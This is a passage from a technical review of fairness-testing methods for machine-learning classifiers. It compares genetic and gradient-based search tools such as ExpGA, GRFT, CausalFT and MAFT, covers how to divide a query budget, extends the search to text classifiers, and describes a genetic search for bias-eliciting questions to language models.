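The formula can change which records survive. The table below shows four made-up applicants, with age as the protected attribute, divided into four bands. The pair difference compares the youngest band with the oldest. The sum starts from the youngest band and counts one output, the probability of approval.

| Applicant | Approval in each age band | Discriminatory | Pair | Sum | Maximum |
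|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30, 0.30, 0.70, 0.30 | Yes | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.10, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | No | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| R | 0.45, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | Yes | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| S | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.35 | No | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the maximum ranks P above Q, and only the sum ranks R above S. The pair difference gets both comparisons wrong. It gives P no chance of selection because the model treats the youngest and oldest bands alike and favours one in the middle. A final check that used the same two bands would also miss P, so a tester using ExpGA on an attribute with several values should check all of them.

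The sum depends on the record's current value. P scores 0.40 in the youngest age band but 1.20 in the third, because the output there differs from the outputs for all three alternatives. GRFT can therefore give very different priorities to two records that differ only in age, whereas a maximum over all pairs of values scores them equally.

Using all the values also takes more queries. With nine age bands, each record needs nine queries instead of two, so under a fixed query limit the search can test fewer than a quarter as many records. But the definition of a discriminatory instance covers every alternative value, so a thorough check needs most of these queries.

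HyFair, a tool by Akash and colleagues, uses a different kind of score and searches by simulated annealing instead of a genetic algorithm. It varies all of one person's protected attributes together and counts the distinct outputs, treating outputs as distinct if they are more than 0.05 apart. For one neural network trained on Census data, it found 2,245 discriminatory instances, but on average only about four reached the highest count, 19. A search that checks only whether the class changes would treat all 2,245 alike.

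This count helps a tester decide which findings to examine first. It is less useful for finding changed decisions, because an applicant like Q has four different outputs but is refused at every age.

### Mutating with more care

ExpGA gives every unprotected feature the same chance of mutating. If only some features determine whether the protected attribute matters, many of these mutations are useless or harmful. In the toy model, a single mutation from married to unmarried reduces a discriminatory applicant's fitness to zero. ChiGA and CausalFT use the data to decide which features to change, though in quite different ways.

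ChiGA replaces ExpGA's local explanations with one chi-squared test per feature. The test counts how often each value of the feature occurs with each predicted class, and compares these counts with those expected if the feature and the prediction were unrelated. The statistic is Σ(O − E)²/E, where O is an observed count and E is an expected one. The higher it is, the more closely the feature is associated with the model's decisions. This gives a single ranking of features for the whole dataset, so ChiGA avoids the thousands of queries that LIME needs for each record.

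*ChiGA* then mutates mostly high-scoring features in records that are already discriminatory, to refine the search. In other records, it mutates mostly low-scoring features, to help the search escape to new regions.

Over all 400 inputs to the toy model, education has a chi-squared score of 206, hours 61, and marital status and sex 4 each. ChiGA would therefore mostly change education and hours in discriminatory applicants, who would stay married. In everyone else it would mostly change marital status. This is the right change for unmarried applicants, because only married applicants can be discriminatory, but a married applicant whose score is slightly too high or too low would have to stay married and change education or hours.

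The scores also show a weakness in ChiGA's assumption that features strongly associated with the output are likely candidates for discrimination. Because the test looks at one feature at a time, it ranks marital status joint last in the toy model, where marital status has little effect on the average decision but determines whether sex matters at all. A test of how much each feature changes the effect of the protected attribute would suit the search better. ChiGA's documentation describes it as faster than the LIME version and more robust across types of model, but gives no measurements.

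CausalFT, by Du and Chen, changes how an existing generator such as ExpGA alters its records. It first uses the training data to estimate a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Among the features that the protected attribute affects directly, it then selects the one with the largest estimated causal effect. For race in the Law School data, this is the law school admission test score, with an effect of 4.75 compared with 2.29 for the next feature.

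The generator then works with pairs of records that may differ in both the protected attribute and the selected feature. For example, if age is protected and weekly hours is the selected feature, a pair might be a 25-year-old who works 40 hours and a 50-year-old who works 20. The generator keeps each record's values for these two features and changes the other features in the same way in both records. Du and Chen reason that the two features influence the prediction together, so the search should keep many combinations of them instead of overwriting them at random.

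A pair like this does not show discrimination by age, since the difference in hours could explain the different decisions. To repair it, CausalFT searches the original test data for a counterpart to each of the two records that differs only in age and receives a different prediction. If it finds one, the generated record and its counterpart form a valid pair. Otherwise, the generated record counts as a failure. Very few possible inputs have such a counterpart, because the test data for Adult contain only about 13,600 records out of 4.81 billion possible inputs. Du and Chen nevertheless report that failed repairs are unlikely, given how many samples the generators produce.

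The causal graph deserves some scepticism. In the graph for Adult, age affects marital status, which affects sex. Marriage doesn't change a person's sex, so at least some of the arrows must reflect statistical association rather than cause. Du and Chen show that the graph is stable, differing by an average of 1.6 arrows when they re-estimate it from resampled data, but a stable graph can still be wrong. They also multiply the estimated effect by a regression coefficient, which normally depends on the units of the features. Finally, the graph describes the training data, so it can miss an interaction that exists only in the model.

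Despite these doubts, CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 cases (93%) when Du and Chen tested it. They ran six generators, including ExpGA, with and without CausalFT on four models and 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and compared three measures each time. CausalFT added at most about 270 seconds.

Only one of the three measures is the share of generated records that are discriminatory. The other two are gaps between groups, calculated on the generated records. Two thirds of the 1,296 cases therefore concern group fairness, where a larger gap does not mean that the generator found more discriminatory instances. The measures can also move in opposite directions. When ExpGA tested a five-layer network for sex discrimination on Adult, CausalFT lowered the discriminatory share from 26.7% to 24.9%, although both group gaps grew. In the example that Du and Chen highlight,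 CausalFT made a modest but worthwhile gain, raising the number of discriminatory instances among 10,000 records from 3,020 to 3,440.

Du and Chen also repeated the experiment with a simpler rule that selects the feature most correlated with the protected attribute. CausalFT did better in 831 cases (64%) and about equally well in 432. The two rules selected the same feature for six of the 18 combinations, which account for 432 cases. In the other 864 cases, CausalFT did better 831 times. So the choice of feature matters, and CausalFT's way of choosing it works well in practice, whether or not the arrows in its graph are causal.

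### How the search fails

When a genetic algorithm goes wrong, it usually keeps running without an error message and returns few discriminatory instances, or many that are nearly the same. A tester who sees only the final count could mistake a low count for a sign of a fair model and a high count for a sign of a thorough test. Recording the fitness values, the success rate and the number of distinct records in every round lets the tester tell these problems apart.

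The simplest case is when the tester sees only predicted classes, because then only discriminatory records have nonzero fitness. If the population contains none, the selection formula divides by zero. A program that avoids this error by drawing records at random is doing a random search, and every fitness value in its log stays at zero until it finds a discriminatory record.

Once the search has found some discriminatory records, predicted classes can be enough to guide selection. In the toy population of 200 profiles, selection by class would keep only the 20 discriminatory ones. After the education swap, 27% of their offspring would be discriminatory, slightly more than the 23% under selection by probability. Probabilities mainly help find the first discriminatory records when these are rare. A tester without probabilities could use more queries on confirmed seeds, or train a substitute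 model on the returned classes and use its probabilities as the fitness.

Saturated probabilities, where nearly all of a model's outputs are close to 0 or 1, cause a similar problem. Multiplying the toy model's score by 10 saturates its probabilities. Every decision stays the same, and so do the 20 discriminatory profiles, but parent A's fitness falls from 0.191 to 0.0003 and parent B's from 0.169 to 0.00005. Selection in proportion to fitness can still work, because it depends only on the ratio between these values. But if the model's interface rounds probabilities to three decimal places, both parents have a fitness of zero. The log then shows mostly zeros and a few values near 1.

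Using log-odds, the unbounded score that the model converts into a probability, only partly solves this. In the modified toy model, changing sex shifts the log-odds by 12 for every married applicant and by 0 for every unmarried one. This distinguishes married from unmarried applicants again, but a married applicant far from the boundary scores the same as one next to it.

Akash and colleagues argue more generally that randomised searches often do badly where the outputs are flat. When HyFair's search stops improving, it uses a constraint solver to find a new discriminatory instance and continues from there, which requires white-box access. In their experiments, the solver they adopted returned instances from different regions, often near the boundary between fair and unfair behaviour, whereas another solver tended to return instances close to each other.

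The opposite problem is that samples can have high fitness without being discriminatory. Suppose that changing sex moves the approval probability of one group of applicants from 0.05 to 0.45, and that of a second group from 0.45 to 0.55. Only the second group is discriminatory, yet ExpGA is four times as likely to select a member of the first. Average fitness then rises from round to round while the success rate hardly changes. The result is still useful to the tester because it shows that the model reacts to sex in the first group, and a different approval threshold would turn this reaction into different decisions.

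One remedy is to search for the boundary directly. *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning* (Dobslaw and Feldt, 2024) presents a method that looks for pairs of inputs on either side of a classifier's decision boundary, with a second objective that spreads the pairs along it. The method is not specific to fairness, but a tester could change the protected attribute in the inputs it finds. Closeness to the boundary isn't sufficient either, so a search for discriminatory instances needs both signals. In the toy model, an unmarried applicant can be right next to the boundary and still get the same decision whatever their sex.

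Near-duplicates are harder to notice because the count of discriminatory instances still looks high. ExpGA rejects exact copies but counts a record as new even if it differs from an earlier one by a single hour of work. In the hour-long test for sex discrimination on Census mentioned earlier, Fan and colleagues report 141,049 discriminatory instances. If about 200 of the 1,000 starting records qualified as seeds, that is about 700 per seed, and many of them may come from the same few weaknesses in the model. If the average distance between new instances and those already on the list falls, the search may be producing near-duplicates.

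Fan and colleagues checked diversity by plotting 1,000 discriminatory instances from each of four generators, with their features reduced to two dimensions. ExpGA's instances covered the largest area. But a few outliers can stretch that area even if most of the points lie in tight clumps, and a two-dimensional plot cannot show every difference between records with 13 features.

Later papers report improvements. *Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* describes AFT, which approximates the model with decision trees and samples paths through them. AFT was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA, and its instances were 1.16 times as diverse. *Boosting Individual Fairness through Mahalanobis Distances Guided Boltzmann Exploratory Testing (Extended Abstract)* uses reinforcement learning to explore more of the valid input space, and reports that the search visits far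 fewer duplicates.

*Cobweb* (Guo, Zhao and Song, 2025) also uses a genetic algorithm but makes diversity part of what it optimises. It starts from a population whose members are as far apart as possible, then rewards records for being discriminatory and for lying in a sparsely populated part of the input space. On seven tabular datasets with a fixed number of queries, it was about 1.6 times as effective and 2.9 times as efficient as earlier methods, and it scored higher on three measures of diversity. This suggests that testers can get more varied instances without giving up speed.

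Near-duplicates can also fill the population, a problem known as early convergence. Fitter records leave more copies in each round, so after enough rounds most of the population may descend from a few seeds. Crossover between nearly identical records changes almost nothing, so only mutation can produce anything new. At ExpGA's settings, mutation skips 54% of Census records in a given round, so more than half of the population could be records the search has already tested. The average fitness then approaches the best fitness, the number of distinct records shrinks, and the search finds fewer and fewer new instances.

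How quickly this happens depends partly on the selection rule. With fitness-proportional selection, the fittest profile in the toy model gets only 1.7 times as many copies as the average married one, so it spreads slowly. Quan and colleagues instead use tournaments, which draw small groups from the fittest tenth of the population and pick the best record in each. Tournaments respond to small differences in fitness but favour a few records much more strongly. This is acceptable in GRFT because it builds a separate population around each seed and stops as soon as it finds discriminatory instances.

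ExpGA runs one population for much longer, so it needs some other source of variety. A tester can raise the mutation rate when the number of distinct records falls, or replace part of the population with unused seeds. ExpGA saves every discriminatory instance outside the population, so replacing the population loses none of the findings. *FairTest* (2026), a genetic search for unfair behaviour in systems of several interacting AI agents, also stores unfair episodes in a separate pool. It uses three fitness functions instead of one to choose the most promising episodes to keep in the population.

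## Dividing the budget between starting points and their surroundings

The local phase searches around starting points, which are discriminatory instances that the global phase found. With a fixed number of trials, a tester can find many starting points or search longer around a few. Generators that follow a neural network's gradients have mostly searched longer around a few. They try up to 10 changes to each seed, keep at most one discriminatory instance, and then take about 1,000 steps around it.

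### More starting points or longer searches

Quan and colleagues compared the two strategies using three such generators, ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair. They gave each run 100,000 local steps and tried four ways of dividing them. The table shows the number of discriminatory instances found, and the last column shows ADF's total divided by its number of starting points.

| Starting points | Steps from each | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | ADF, per starting point |
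|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 17,694 | 15,438 | 13,232 | 177 |
| 200 | 500 | 21,623 | 19,332 | 16,223 | 108 |
| 400 | 250 | 25,341 | 23,058 | 19,296 | 63 |
| 500 | 200 | 27,525 | 24,834 | 20,984 | 55 |

All three generators found more instances each time the number of starting points rose. Between the first row and the last, the gain was 56% for ADF, 61% for EIDIG and 59% for NeuronFair.

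The last column suggests that this happens because a long search around one point keeps returning to records it has already counted. If the starting points were equally good in every run, ADF's first 200 steps found a new instance every 3.6 steps, while steps 501 to 1,000 found one every 7.3 steps. In the toy loan model, no local search could find more than 20 discriminatory profiles, however many steps it took.

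The study leaves out the computation needed to find the starting points, which Quan and colleagues consider minimal because the global phase takes 10 steps per seed and the local phase takes 1,000 steps per starting point. But many seeds lead to no starting point, and finding 500 starting points takes five times as much computation as finding 100.

If finding one starting point takes g steps, the last row requires 500 × (200 + g) steps in total and the first row requires 100 × (1,000 + g). The two rows yield the same number of instances per step when g is about 160 for ADF, 180 for EIDIG and 170 for NeuronFair.

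On ordinary models, ADF finds an average of 361 starting points from 1,000 seeds, so finding each one takes at most 28 steps. Counting these steps reduces the advantage of using 500 starting points from 56% to 40%. On one set of models retrained to be fairer, ADF finds only 63 starting points, so each can take as many as 159 steps to find, and the advantage disappears. The calculation is rough because global and local steps take different amounts of computation. Starting points in fairer models also tend to have fewer instances around them, which favours shorter local searches.

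Results from I&D, the seed selection method described earlier, also support finding more starting points, but with diminishing returns. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which the number of instances found grew linearly with the number of discriminatory seeds. When they tested Aequitas on four types of model, I&D raised the average number of starting points 14.5-fold, from 6 to 87, but the number of instances found in the local phase rose only 7.4-fold, from 266 to 1,967. Each starting point therefore led to about half as many instances as before, perhaps because the searches overlapped.

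Extra starting points are also less useful if the generator doesn't check that they are discriminatory. DICE passes several candidates per seed to its local phase, including some that are not. *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, a supplement to the study by Quan and colleagues, reports that DICE found more discriminatory instances than ADF and EIDIG on Census and Bank but took longer. On COMPAS and LSAC it found fewer, possibly because too many of its candidates were not discriminatory.

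### How GRFT works

Quan and colleagues designed GRFT (Genetic-Random Fairness Testing) to put more effort into the global phase. It reverses ExpGA's arrangement by using a genetic algorithm to find starting points and then searching around them at random. It needs only black-box access and uses no explanations.

GRFT first divides the training data into four clusters and takes 1,000 seeds from them. For each seed, it then

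1. creates a population of 100 records by changing randomly chosen unprotected features of the seed by up to five units in either direction,
2. computes every record's fitness, summed over all values of the protected attribute, and checks whether the record is discriminatory,
3. stops and saves all the discriminatory records if the population contains any,
4. otherwise keeps the fittest record and replaces the others with offspring, and
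5. repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 10 rounds.

GRFT chooses each offspring's two parents by the tournaments described earlier, drawing three records at random from the fittest ten for each parent. If the three are distinct, the fittest record in the population wins 30% of tournaments. Crossover and mutation both have a rate of 0.5. Crossover exchanges values at random positions, so the features it moves need not be neighbours, unlike in ExpGA. Mutation changes three unprotected features by up to five units each.

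The local phase is much simpler. From each starting point, GRFT changes one random unprotected feature by one unit, up or down. If the new record is discriminatory, GRFT saves it and continues from there. If not, it goes back to the previous record and tries again, for 1,000 steps in total. This default is much longer than the 200 steps that did best in the budget study, but it matches the limit that Quan and colleagues gave the gradient-based tools.

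Because of the stopping rule, the genetic algorithm may often stop before it evolves anything. If 1% of the records around a seed are discriminatory, an initial population of 100 contains at least one of them 63% of the time. At 5%, the chance is over 99%. When it does, GRFT stops before any selection, crossover or mutation, and has in effect sampled 100 random variations of the seed. Quan and colleagues attribute the strength of the global phase to the genetic algorithm, but they don't report how many seeds stop in the first round. Evolution probably matters most on fairer models, where the first population is more likely to contain no discriminatory records.

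### How many starting points each method finds

One of the hardest tests used models that Quan and colleagues had retrained to ignore the protected attribute. They did this by adding copies of the training records with a different value of that attribute and the same label. From 1,000 seeds, GRFT's global phase found an average of 2,652 discriminatory instances per dataset, compared with 112 for NeuronFair, 84 for ExpGA, 63 for ADF and 59 for EIDIG. GRFT can find more instances than it has seeds because it saves every discriminatory record in a population.

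GRFT's average is probably too high. Its global count for Bank is 7,931, exactly the number Quan and colleagues report for both phases together. On versions of the same models that store their weights less precisely, the global count for Bank is only 1,501. Without Bank, GRFT's average falls to about 1,330, which is still 11 times NeuronFair's average on the same four datasets.

GRFT also tests many more records to get this result. It can test 1,000 records per seed, in 10 rounds of 100, whereas the gradient-based tools take at most 10 steps. On the published averages, it finds about 42 times as many starting points as ADF, but it may test up to 100 times as many records per seed, so it may need more trials to find each one. If every seed used its full allowance, the global phase would test a million records, compared with 2.65 million local steps for 2,652 starting points. The budget study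 ignored the global phase, but a tester using GRFT cannot, because it could account for more than a quarter of all tests.

Quan and colleagues attribute ExpGA's low count to its first phase, which only selects seeds and doesn't search for discriminatory instances. Comparing the tools on this count therefore puts ExpGA at a disadvantage, although it also finds far fewer instances than GRFT overall.

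### Swapping the phases

Quan and colleagues combined GRFT's global and local phases with those of EIDIG and NeuronFair to separate the contributions of the two phases. They used 1,000 seeds from Census, limited the global phase to 10 rounds and the local phase to 100 steps, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Global phase | Local phase | Instances | Seconds | Instances per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
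| GRFT | GRFT (random) | 13,079 | 1.79 | 7,300 |
| GRFT | EIDIG | 23,039 | 706 | 33 |
| GRFT | NeuronFair | 19,738 | 2,497 | 8 |
| EIDIG | GRFT (random) | 2,340 | 22 | 104 |
| NeuronFair | GRFT (random) | 1,944 | 29 | 68 |

When the local steps were random, replacing EIDIG's global phase with GRFT's produced 5.6 times as many discriminatory instances. Replacing GRFT's local phase with EIDIG's raised the number by only 76% and took almost 400 times as long. A tester with a fast model would do better to run GRFT again from new seeds.

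This experiment doesn't hold the number of trials constant, though, because every starting point gets its own 100 local steps. A global phase that finds more starting points therefore leads to more local steps, and some of the 5.6-fold gain comes from this extra searching. The budget study is better evidence on how to divide a fixed number of steps, while the swap shows that GRFT can quickly find enough starting points to use a larger number of steps.

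The swap also shows that gradients still help in the local phase. Starting from the same global phase, EIDIG's and NeuronFair's local steps both found more discriminatory instances than random steps did. Whether gradients are worth using depends on how much computation each step takes.

### The algorithm and the batches

The times in the table depend on how the programs run as well as how they search. GRFT processes its seeds in batches, sending many records to the model in one call, which is much faster than sending them one at a time, especially on a graphics card. Quan and colleagues say that the gradient-based tools are hard to batch because each change depends on the gradients for a particular pair of records.

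EIDIG's global phase took most of the 22 seconds in its row, since GRFT completed both of its phases in 1.79 seconds. But EIDIG's global phase takes at most 10,000 steps, while GRFT's can test up to a million records. GRFT therefore did more tests in less time, which suggests that batching, along with avoiding gradients, explains much of its speed. Programmers routinely compute gradients in batches when they train neural networks, so a batched version of EIDIG might come closer to GRFT's speed. Quan and colleagues didn't test such a version, or a version of GRFT that handles one record at a time.

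Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, provide a cleaner test of batching. MAFT follows the same procedure as EIDIG but needs only black-box access, because it estimates each gradient from the model's outputs. To find how the output f responds to feature i, it raises that feature by a small amount h and computes

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x)) / h

where eᵢ means that only feature i changes. A record with n features needs n + 1 evaluations, one for the original and one for each altered copy. A simple program makes n + 1 separate calls to the model. MAFT puts all the altered copies in one batch, so it needs only two calls.

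Both versions do the same calculation, so any difference in time comes from batching. On MEPS15, a medical dataset with 137 features, the unbatched version was far slower. The batched version computed 1,000 gradients in under 10 seconds on every dataset, nearly as fast as EIDIG. Over a complete search, MAFT found 5.6% more instances than EIDIG, but its speed was 16% lower.

Batching saves time but does not reduce the number of queries. A MAFT gradient on MEPS15 takes 138 queries either way. Run times measured on a local computer are therefore a poor guide to the cost of testing a model whose owner charges for each record.

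### Choosing a division

No single division suits every system. *FairTest*, the genetic search for unfairness among interacting AI agents, generates 7,500 episodes in each round and continues with only some of them. The effect of keeping 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% on the number of failures varied between environments, so a small pilot is worth running before committing the whole budget.

The pilot can also show when to stop searching around a starting point. A good rule is to move on when the rate of new instances falls below the average rate so far, including the steps it took to find the starting point. With ADF's figures and 28 steps to find each starting point, the average after 200 local steps is 24%, but the next 300 find new instances at a rate of only 18%, so it is better to move on. If finding each starting point takes 500 steps, the average after 500 local steps is 11%, and the next 500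 still find new instances at a rate of 14%, so it is better to continue. Longer local searches make sense when starting points are rare, as long as their surroundings keep producing new instances.

When the tester has a fast local copy of the model, time is usually the main limit, and GRFT's approach works well. The tester can run large batches, take many starting points and search around each with random steps, at first capping each search at about 200 steps rather than 1,000. Gradient-based local steps are worth adding if the tester has white-box access, wants as many instances as possible from a fixed set of starting points, and can let the program run for hours.

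When queries are scarce, it is better to start with existing records. With sex as the protected attribute, each record takes two queries, while checking one GRFT population takes 200, so a limit of 1,000 allows only five populations. At the average rate of 4.1% that Ma and colleagues found for random records, a tester would find about ten starting points with 500 queries and could use the other 500 for 25 random steps around each. At the 0.7% rate for sex in Census, the tester would find only one or two and would have to search longer around them.

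Random local steps also use fewer queries than estimated gradients. On a version of Census with 12 features, MAFT needs 26 queries to estimate the gradients for a pair of records. Even if it reuses them for five steps, each step takes about seven queries, including the check, while a random step takes two. In the swap experiment, EIDIG's local phase found 76% more instances than random steps did. A similar gain for MAFT probably wouldn't justify its query count, which is more than three times as high per step.

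A tester with only a few hundred queries may learn more from measuring differences between groups than from searching for discriminatory instances. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method for auditing language models that chooses each batch of queries to improve its estimate of such a difference, and reports the error after 250 queries. This answers a different question, but it gives a usable result from a budget that would barely cover one GRFT population.

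How to divide the budget also depends on the purpose of the test. The budget study counts instances without measuring how varied they are, and Guo and colleagues criticise searches around fixed seeds for covering too little of the input space. A tester who wants to know which kinds of applicants a model treats unfairly should favour many starting points from different clusters, even if longer searches around a few would give a higher count.

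## Applying the method to text

To apply ExpGA to text, a tester must first find the sensitive words, which take the place of the protected attribute's column in a table. Sentences also differ in length, so ExpGA's usual way of recombining seeds does not work. Fan and colleagues adapted both steps and tested the result on classifiers that predict whether a film review is positive or negative, with gender and country as the protected attributes.

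### Finding the sensitive words

ExpGA finds sensitive words with a knowledge graph, a network of words joined by labelled relations. Fan and colleagues built the graph by hand, which has to be done only once. They started with the protected attributes and took relations such as "IsA" (which links "America" to "country") and "RelatedTo" from ConceptNet, an open multilingual knowledge graph. They then extended the graph with GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. They added a word if its similarity to one already in the graph exceeded 0.7. ExpGA treats any word with a path to the protected attribute as sensitive.

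This rule is broad enough to count "master" as a gender word, because a master is a person and a person has a gender. The same reasoning would cover "teacher" or "neighbour". GloVe can broaden the selection further, because words that are merely associated with each other also tend to appear in similar contexts.

For text, ExpGA ranks the words with SHAP instead of LIME. A review becomes a seed if at least one sensitive word is among its 20 most influential words. This criterion is stricter for longer reviews. In the IMDB dataset, reviews average 210 words, so a sensitive word has to be in roughly the top tenth. In SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, they average about 19 words, so a typical review becomes a seed if it contains any sensitive word, regardless of the SHAP ranking.

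### A separate population for each review

Tabular seeds can share one population because they have the same columns. But swapping the tenth to fifteenth words of two unrelated reviews would usually produce nonsense, so ExpGA builds a separate population from each text seed. It picks 20 non-sensitive words at random, finds a near-synonym for each with GloVe, and uses these to make 20 variants of the review, which form a population of 21 with the original. The variants are identical except at the replaced words, so crossover can swap a passage between two of them without breaking the sentence.

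The crossover rate is 0.5, the mutation rate is 0.05, and the search runs for 20 rounds. Mutation also replaces words with near-synonyms, about ten per round in an average IMDB review and one in an average SST review. An SST review of 19 words doesn't have 20 different words to replace, and Fan and colleagues don't explain what ExpGA does in that case.

Separate populations keep the text readable but greatly limit crossover. It can only combine different wordings of the same review, whereas in the toy loan model it combined one applicant's education with another's hours. The search also tests at most 21 × 20 = 420 versions of each seed.

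### The "male master" pair

One IMDB review praises a silent film and calls its director, Robertson, "a master of pace, camera angles and montage". ExpGA identifies "master" as a gender word. It would compare "actor" with "actress", but "master" has no such counterpart in the graph, so ExpGA creates two copies of the review, one with "male master" and one with "female master".

As with tabular records, the fitness is the gap between the model's probabilities for the two copies, and the pair counts as discriminatory only if the predicted classes differ. A convolutional neural network (CNN) classified the "male master" copy as positive and the "female master" copy as negative, so the review is a discriminatory instance. The original wording, which has neither adjective, is not used in the comparison.

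The search has to find text in which swapping "male" for "female" changes the model's prediction. Suppose a sentiment model adds up a weight for each word and predicts "positive" if the total is at least zero. "Male" adds 0.1, "female" subtracts 0.3, and the rest of the review adds r. Two copies of a review that differ only in this word form a discriminatory pair when −0.1 ≤ r < 0.3. If r is 0.8, the model predicts "positive" for both copies, with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.62. Replacing one enthusiastic word with a milder one might lower r to 0.2. The probabilities of "positive" would then be 0.57 and 0.48, so the predictions would differ.

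The fitness rises only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.10. Every variant contains the same sensitive word, so their fitness values can be too close for selection to have much effect. Tabular populations usually vary more, because the records come from different people.

### Is it a fair test?

"Female master" is grammatical, but few reviewers would write it, and "male master" is even odder. The test still shows that the model's prediction depends on a gender word that has nothing to do with the film's quality. It is less clear whether the model would treat real reviews of male and female directors differently, since reviewers normally convey a director's gender through names and pronouns.

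The review's next sentence makes the problem worse because it begins "He has also drawn brilliantly natural performances". ExpGA's published procedure replaces only one sensitive word, so the second copy describes a female master and then calls her "he". Any change in the model's output may be due to this incoherence. A better pair would change every word that refers to the director's gender, including the name if it suggests one.

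Replacing words automatically can also go wrong in other ways. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (2022) gives the example of turning "white house" into "black house", a change that has nothing to do with race. It also points out that some pairs of texts look alike but do not deserve the same treatment, and it aims for pairs that people intuitively think a classifier should treat alike.

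Changing one word can also miss discrimination that depends on two attributes. *HInter* (2025) tests language models by changing words for two attributes, such as race and gender, separately and then together. It looks for texts where neither change alone affects the output but both together do.

To check whether the odd phrasing is affecting the predictions, the tester could replace "male" and "female" with a pair of adjectives that should not matter, such as "tall" and "short", and count how often the prediction changes. If it changes as often as it did with the gender words, the model is probably sensitive to any unusual adjective, and the original result is little evidence of gender bias.

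### Results on film reviews

Fan and colleagues drew 1,000 random reviews from each dataset and tested a CNN and a logistic regression model.

| Dataset and attribute | CNN: instances | CNN: success rate | Logistic regression: instances | Logistic regression: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, gender | 2,477 | 5.60% | 1,292 | 1.66% |
| IMDB, country | 357 | 1.46% | 257 | 1.49% |
| SST, gender | 105 | 2.29% | 620 | 5.65% |
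| SST, country | 252 | 5.40% | 234 | 4.74% |

The success rates are far below the average of about 49% on tabular data. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the limited choice of replacements, since a word has only a few synonyms that keep the sentence correct, while a table cell can take many values. Finding one instance took 13 to 119 seconds on IMDB and 2 to 15 seconds on SST, a difference they attribute to the longer reviews on IMDB.

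The task probably contributes as well. Sex and age are related to income in the Census data, so they help a model predict it. A gender word is weak evidence of whether a reviewer liked a film, and a 210-word review contains many words that are much stronger evidence. Changing the gender word is therefore likely to change the predicted class only for reviews close to the decision boundary.

Another likely reason is that ExpGA's seeds need not be discriminatory. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) extends ADF, the gradient-based generator, to text. When the extended generator started from texts that were already discriminatory, 91.7% of the distinct texts it produced were discriminatory, and even random changes gave a rate of 82.69%. The models and datasets differ from Fan and colleagues', but the gap is so large that a tester should first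 confirm that some texts are discriminatory and then search around those.

Different wordings of one review also count as separate instances. With at most 420 versions per seed, the 2,477 instances for gender in IMDB could come from as few as six reviews. Fan and colleagues describe a test without the genetic algorithm only for tabular data, so it is unknown how much the algorithm adds for text.

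### The comparison with MT-NLP

*Metamorphic Testing and Certified Mitigation of Fairness Violations in NLP Models* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2020) introduced MT-NLP, the only baseline in the text experiments. Metamorphic testing checks whether two related inputs produce outputs with the expected relation, which here means the same class. MT-NLP also uses a knowledge graph to find sensitive words, then alters the sentences in two ways and checks every result.

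In tests for gender discrimination on IMDB reviews, ExpGA had a success rate of 5.60% on the CNN, compared with 0.64% for MT-NLP. On logistic regression, the rates were 1.66% and 0.76%. ExpGA was also more than five times as fast per instance. But Fan and colleagues could not get MT-NLP's code, so they copied its figures from the earlier paper instead of running it on their own models and computer. Differences in the models, the hardware or the choice of reviews could explain part of the gap.

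The speed comparison is the weaker of the two. Multiplying MT-NLP's time per instance (90.73 seconds for the CNN and 76.25 for logistic regression) by the number of instances gives 28 hours for both models, which suggests that both figures come from a single total and not from timing each model. On logistic regression, MT-NLP also found slightly more instances than ExpGA (1,322 against 1,292), although it needed more than twice as many tests. The CNN result favours ExpGA strongly enough that it may well hold in a rerun, but the logistic regression result could easily change.

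### Searching for unequal treatment by language models

ExpGA's fitness function still works on a large language model that has to answer "approve" or "deny" and whose probabilities the tester can read, because the model is then a classifier. Most people use these models for open-ended answers, however, and two answers to the same question will differ, so the class flip no longer works as a test.

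In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) replace it with another language model's judgement. Their genetic algorithm evolves questions with a slot for the protected attribute, such as a "male/female" co-founder's request for an email proposing how to split a company's shares. In that example, Grok-4 proposed 40% for the male founder, but an equal split of 33% each when the founder was female.

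For each version of a question, the search collects three answers from the model under test. A judge model reads all the answers together and gives four scores:

- B, the strength of the bias, from 1 to 5,
- R, how relevant the attribute is to a good answer, from 1 to 5,
- A, how openly the answers acknowledge the bias, from 1 to 5, and
- F, whether the difference comes from refusing to answer for one group, from 0 to 1.

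With the settings that Staab and colleagues used, the fitness is

B × (6 − R)/5 × (6 − A)/5 × (1 − F/2)

A question scores 3.2 when the bias is clear (B = 4), the attribute has little relevance (R = 2), and there is no acknowledgement (A = 1) or refusal. If the attribute is highly relevant (R = 5), as in some medical questions, the score falls to 0.8. The search saves questions that score above 1.8 for race and religion, or above 1.4 for sex.

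The seeds are hand-written questions, which do not have to produce biased answers. For race and religion, almost none of the early questions scored highly. Each round holds about 200 questions. To mutate a question, the search writes one on a new topic 50% of the time, writes a new one on the same topic 20% of the time, and refines the existing one 30% of the time. It also allocates more questions to subject areas that have produced high scores. The method has no crossover, so it resembles ExpGA mainly in its use of fitness and selection.

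Across six smaller models, the search tried about 24,800 questions and yielded 736 candidates, or 3%. An automatic similarity check removed 42 of these, and human reviewers rejected another 195 as repetitive. Tabular searches also produce near-duplicates. Staab and colleagues tested nine other models from 2025 on the final benchmark, CAB, which has 407 questions. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the least bias and Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B the most, but all nine averages were low. For sex, the bias score ranged from 1.41 to 1.95 on the five-point scale. Replacing explicit labels with names typical of each group cut the average fitness by about 40%.

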